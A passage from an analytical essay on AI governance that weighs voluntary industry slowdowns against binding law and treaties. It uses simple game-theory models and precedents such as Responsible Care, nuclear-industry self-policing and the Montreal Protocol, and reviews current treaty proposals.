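Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two sides differ mainly over how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, a slowdown in democratic countries might nearly fit within the American lead. If it takes ten years, the third step of Amodei's plan, which he describes in the least detail, becomes the most important.

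### The suspicion of self-interest

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, and announced eleven days later that it was slowing down. Karpf had written in September that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) remarked of Altman's worries, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the slowdown, at a time when the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. The shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85.

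A general slowdown can benefit a leading company by making it harder to overtake. A company that has just raised $81 billion can also afford strict testing more easily than a start-up can.

But the rise in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of its motives. Investors may have thought that extra caution made a disaster or a government ban less likely. They may also have thought that a six-week delay would cost very little, which fits Lifland's estimate. Some of Amodei's proposals could also hurt Anthropic badly. A government with the power to block training could block Anthropic's, and the company would remain liable for harm even if it had followed every rule.

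The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require is consistent with either view of him. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but feared doing so alone would do a little by itself and ask for a law that made all its rivals do more, but so would a company that mainly wanted the credit. Somewhat better evidence may come in January, when Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training or whether to extend the delay.

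## Whether voluntary commitments can replace a treaty

Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days and wants a law requiring every developer to wait at least 60 days. A simple two-player game shows why a company might reasonably want both, and when it would not need a law.

### Two developers and an outsider

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows one developer's payoffs in three versions of the game, and the other faces the same choice. The numbers are illustrative.

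| Version | Both slow | It slows, the other races | It races, the other slows | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone pays best | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Slowing together pays best | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Slowing together would pay best, but an outsider keeps racing | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

In the first version, the developers do better if both slow down (3 points each) than if both race (2 points each). But whatever the other does, a developer gets one more point by racing: 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because a developer that trusts its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

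Penalties can remove the incentive to race. Racing brings one extra point, so it no longer has an advantage when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty reaches 1. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, a penalty of 4 points is enough. If they catch one in twenty, the penalty has to be 20 points, and if there is no chance of detection, no penalty is large enough.

Now suppose that a race could end in a disaster that ruins the winner too, so that slowing together is worth 5. A developer that thinks the other will slow with probability *q* expects 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from slowing and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q* from racing. Slowing is at least as good as racing when *q* is at least one half. In this game, called a stag hunt, developers can cooperate without penalties if trust and checks make each think that the other will probably slow. If both doubt this, they will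 race and be worse off than if both had slowed.

The final case adds an outsider that keeps racing, so any developer that slows loses 2 points. Racing is then the better choice even for a developer that is certain its rival will slow, since it gets 4 points from racing and 3 from slowing. Trust between the two therefore no longer helps. To make slowing the better choice whatever the rival does, the expected penalty for racing would have to be 3 points. The alternative is to limit the damage from the outsider. If a slowing developer loses only half a point, slowing is the better choice for any developer at least 75% sure its rival will slow.

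Voluntary commitments can work between developers that would rather slow down together than win alone, can see what the others are doing, and would lose little ground to anyone outside the agreement. A developer that would rather win alone needs a penalty to restrain it, and voluntary commitments do not restrain developers that haven't made them.

Real commitments may correspond to different games in game theory. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. These pairings seem about right, because a company loses little by publishing a safety framework if its rivals publish theirs, whereas holding back a finished model may lose it the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma comparison, arguing that racing is not even in the racer's own interest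 because it increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

### How dangerous a race must be before companies slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a more realistic game after Amodei's September essay. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

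If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep pace with safety without government involvement. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, as in the stag hunt, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both race, both firms' profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*. Starting level with safety, the firms do at least as well by pacing forever as by racing forever if

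*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

where *λ* is the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate. Suppose that racing would raise profits by 20% a year and that safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing then gives up 10 percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile for the firms only if racing carries a risk of disaster of about 10% a year.

Few people outside the industry would accept a risk anywhere near that high. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society. But a company that counts only part of those losses will still race at some levels of danger where the public would want it to hold back. This is the best general argument for binding rules, and it applies even if every developer is honest and well informed.

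Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators could let rivals respond sooner, provided the rivals learn enough of what the evaluators find.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. Each company assessed itself every year and set its own targets, much as each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove,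 but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. The paper compared how quickly members and non-members improved, using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The paper weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for its size and sector.

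Firms with worse emissions for their sector were more likely to join the programme. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so King and Lenox warn against claiming too strongly that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it did not speed up its members' progress. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions nearly halved over the period, but non-members were responsible for the faster improvement after 1990.

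*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry may suffer, so each firm is tempted to free ride, benefiting from others' restraint while showing none. If outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, a careless company can also gain a good reputation through membership without taking the same care.

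The study is a limited guide to AI. It concerns one programme, and members may have looked dirtier at the start only because they reported their emissions more accurately. The codes also covered preparedness for accidents, which toxic emissions do not measure.

Responsible Care later became stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry was citing a new management system and a security programme with mandatory third-party verification. King says a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

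King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. Nobody has comparable data on AI developers, so Wang and colleagues could score companies against the White House commitments only on what the companies chose to publish.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear operators did better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes it as a surprising success. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so in terms of the game, joint caution is worth more than getting ahead alone.

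INPO's reviews have consequences. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways it holds plants to account. The grades are confidential, which presumably makes operators more candid but means the public has to take them on trust.

Rees also credits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice sent its own assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The blogger Devanney thinks much less of the regulator and credits insurance instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators effectively insure one another against a major accident, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

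The disagreement matters for AI because one account supports having a strong regulator, while the other supports making developers share the cost of one another's disasters. But Congress created both the commission and the insurance scheme, so INPO is a poor precedent for voluntary commitments without legal backing, even if Devanney is right.

It also had an easier task. Few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and a reckless foreign operator could not take customers from a careful American plant. There are also few AI developers, but their customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon.

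### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, faced the problem in the third version of the game. If some countries stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), factories elsewhere could make them instead. The treaty therefore required its parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside it and later to stop exporting to them. The parties also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

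These measures reduced what a country could gain by staying outside the treaty and what it could take from countries that complied. A country could avoid them by joining or, in some cases, by showing that it met the same controls. Developing countries also got more time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help cover the costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

Both trade measures and substitutes for CFCs contributed to this success. Industry found substitutes for most uses, so a country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. A government that gave up the most powerful AI might have no substitute that offered the same military or economic advantage.

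It is also easier to stop a refrigerator at a border than a model, because anybody can copy a model's weights over the internet. Restricting trade in the specialised chips that train models is more promising, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. The United States already restricts their export to China. But China cannot escape those controls by accepting safety rules, whereas a country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by accepting its rules. A country has little reason to join an agreement if joining leaves it under the same restrictions.

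### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding AI treaty already exists, but it had not taken effect by September 2025. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it.

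If a state ratifies the convention, its duties apply directly only to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The state must also address the risks from all other companies, but it can choose whether to apply the same duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". A government could perhaps argue that voluntary commitments are such a measure, in which case the treaty would depend on the commitments it was supposed to replace.

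The convention also has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is debatable whether the research exemption would cover an unreleased model that breaks into another company's computers, as it is under the EU's AI Act.

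On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the convention resembles the Vienna Convention of 1985, with high obligation but low precision and delegation. States report to one another at a conference, and no international court rules on whether they have complied. The much more precise Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, so a vague treaty can be a useful start. But a developer that kept the Seoul commitments in full would be under tighter limits than the convention necessarily imposes.

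### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The slower risk is that states never agree on a text. In 2013, before OpenAI existed, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice a single government can block a decision.

By October 2026 a large majority of countries wanted to go further. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven other countries wanted a draft in 2027.

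In November, the conference's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Instead, they gave experts two years to draw up rules, without deciding whether those rules would be binding. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia. The Science Diplomat reported that month, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

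Treaties can be negotiated faster than this. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the same UN forum, and they signed the treaty 14 months later. But the United States, Russia and China did not join. The treaty could still protect many people without them, because most countries had used or stored landmines. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all frontier developers.

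### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement that starts with the United States and China. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the two countries would lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades, though people could keep using existing models.

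The draft limits the computing operations that go into training a model:

| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The prohibition starts at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and better algorithms keep increasing what the same computing power can achieve.

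To verify compliance, governments would first find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and tamper-resistant devices in the chips might later handle some of the monitoring.

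The limit of 16 is sensible. A cluster of that size would need roughly two to five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, depending on its efficiency. But it could reach 10²² within about three weeks, so a group trying to avoid the approval process for smaller models might well succeed.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms could produce dangerous models within the limits on computing power. Restrictions on research are much harder to check, and they propose using interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) develops the idea, with inspectors who work for a technical body staffed by signatory countries, but leaves open which research to prohibit.

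As in the first game, the penalty must rise as the chance of detection falls. If inspectors detected nine out of ten secret data centres but only one in ten secret research projects, the penalty for the research would have to be nine times as large to deter equally well. Detection may also get harder, because a whistleblower has to be a person and AI agents now do a growing share of the research at leading companies.

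Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions and visa bans. These measures are the closest to the Montreal Protocol. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project. A nuclear-armed state might treat that as an attack, so carrying out the threat would be far more dangerous than enforcing a ban on imported refrigerators.

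Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian control. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, and propose a series of smaller steps towards it.

Even a strict treaty might not last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the START nuclear treaty of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent. START ran for 15 years and, as is usual for arms control treaties, let parties withdraw with six months' notice. A government planning to leave an AI treaty with such a clause could spend those months preparing to race others in AI development.

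### Who is asking for an agreement now

Calls for international rules increased after the summer's break-ins. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, the lawyers Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton (2026) called for urgent legal efforts. A candidate to lead the United Nations wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

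The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has the best opportunity to act on such calls, because Britain will lead the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four "guardrails" for what he calls a Manchester Compact:

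- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants "urgent international agreement" on these guardrails, but the announcement does not describe the compact as a treaty or as binding, and it mentions no penalty or limit on capability. The compact could become another Seoul text with support from more governments, although the third guardrail would improve on Seoul if it gave the experts a right of access.

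American support is doubtful. President Trump told a UN meeting in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, a few hours before Burnham proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI at the same meeting (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

More than 70 members of both houses of the UK Parliament asked Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that this was not the right approach.

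### Four positions

President Trump thinks voluntary commitments are enough because AI companies should police themselves. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute is more guarded, but he also sees the September accord as a step towards self-regulation. Their view has some support, since OpenAI paused training and Anthropic delayed it when no law required either. However, nothing obliged xAI or Meta to do the same, and the companies' own proposals now include limits that would apply to everyone. Responsible Care is also a discouraging precedent for a programme that cannot punish its members.

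The Biden White House expected voluntary commitments to lead to law, and called its own a first step. Singer hopes for something similar between China and the West, and Stuart Russell hopes the New Delhi commitments will start a process that leads to binding agreements. The record so far favors this view, since California and the European Union have turned several promises into legal duties. But the EU had proposed its law before the companies promised anything, and several companies have since weakened the promise to stop, which is the most important one to preserve in law.

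Other critics suspect that promises delay law by making it look unnecessary. Alex Pascal, who wants liability and regulation instead of self-policing, and Dave Karpf, who objects to companies shaping their own rules, come closest to this position. King and Lenox's finding that a voluntary programme can shelter poor performers partly supports it. There is little evidence of actual delay, since Congress was deadlocked before the accord and California legislated despite the earlier commitments. Waiting for a treaty can also delay law. Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so British developers could remain without one for as long as G20 members disagree.

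Scher and colleagues believe that only a treaty would be enough, because if only cautious actors stop, the others will continue. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI shares their aim and, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urges governments not to wait for another warning. They are right that American companies' promises to one another cannot stop an outsider from continuing. Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a long American slowdown would need China's cooperation.

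Measures short of a treaty can still be useful. A slowdown of a few weeks does not depend on what China does, and an American law could impose one on most of the leading developers. The United States would need such a law to carry out a treaty anyway. A treaty would also need inspectors who know how to examine a frontier developer, and METR and the AI security institutes are learning to do this mainly through access that companies have given them voluntarily.
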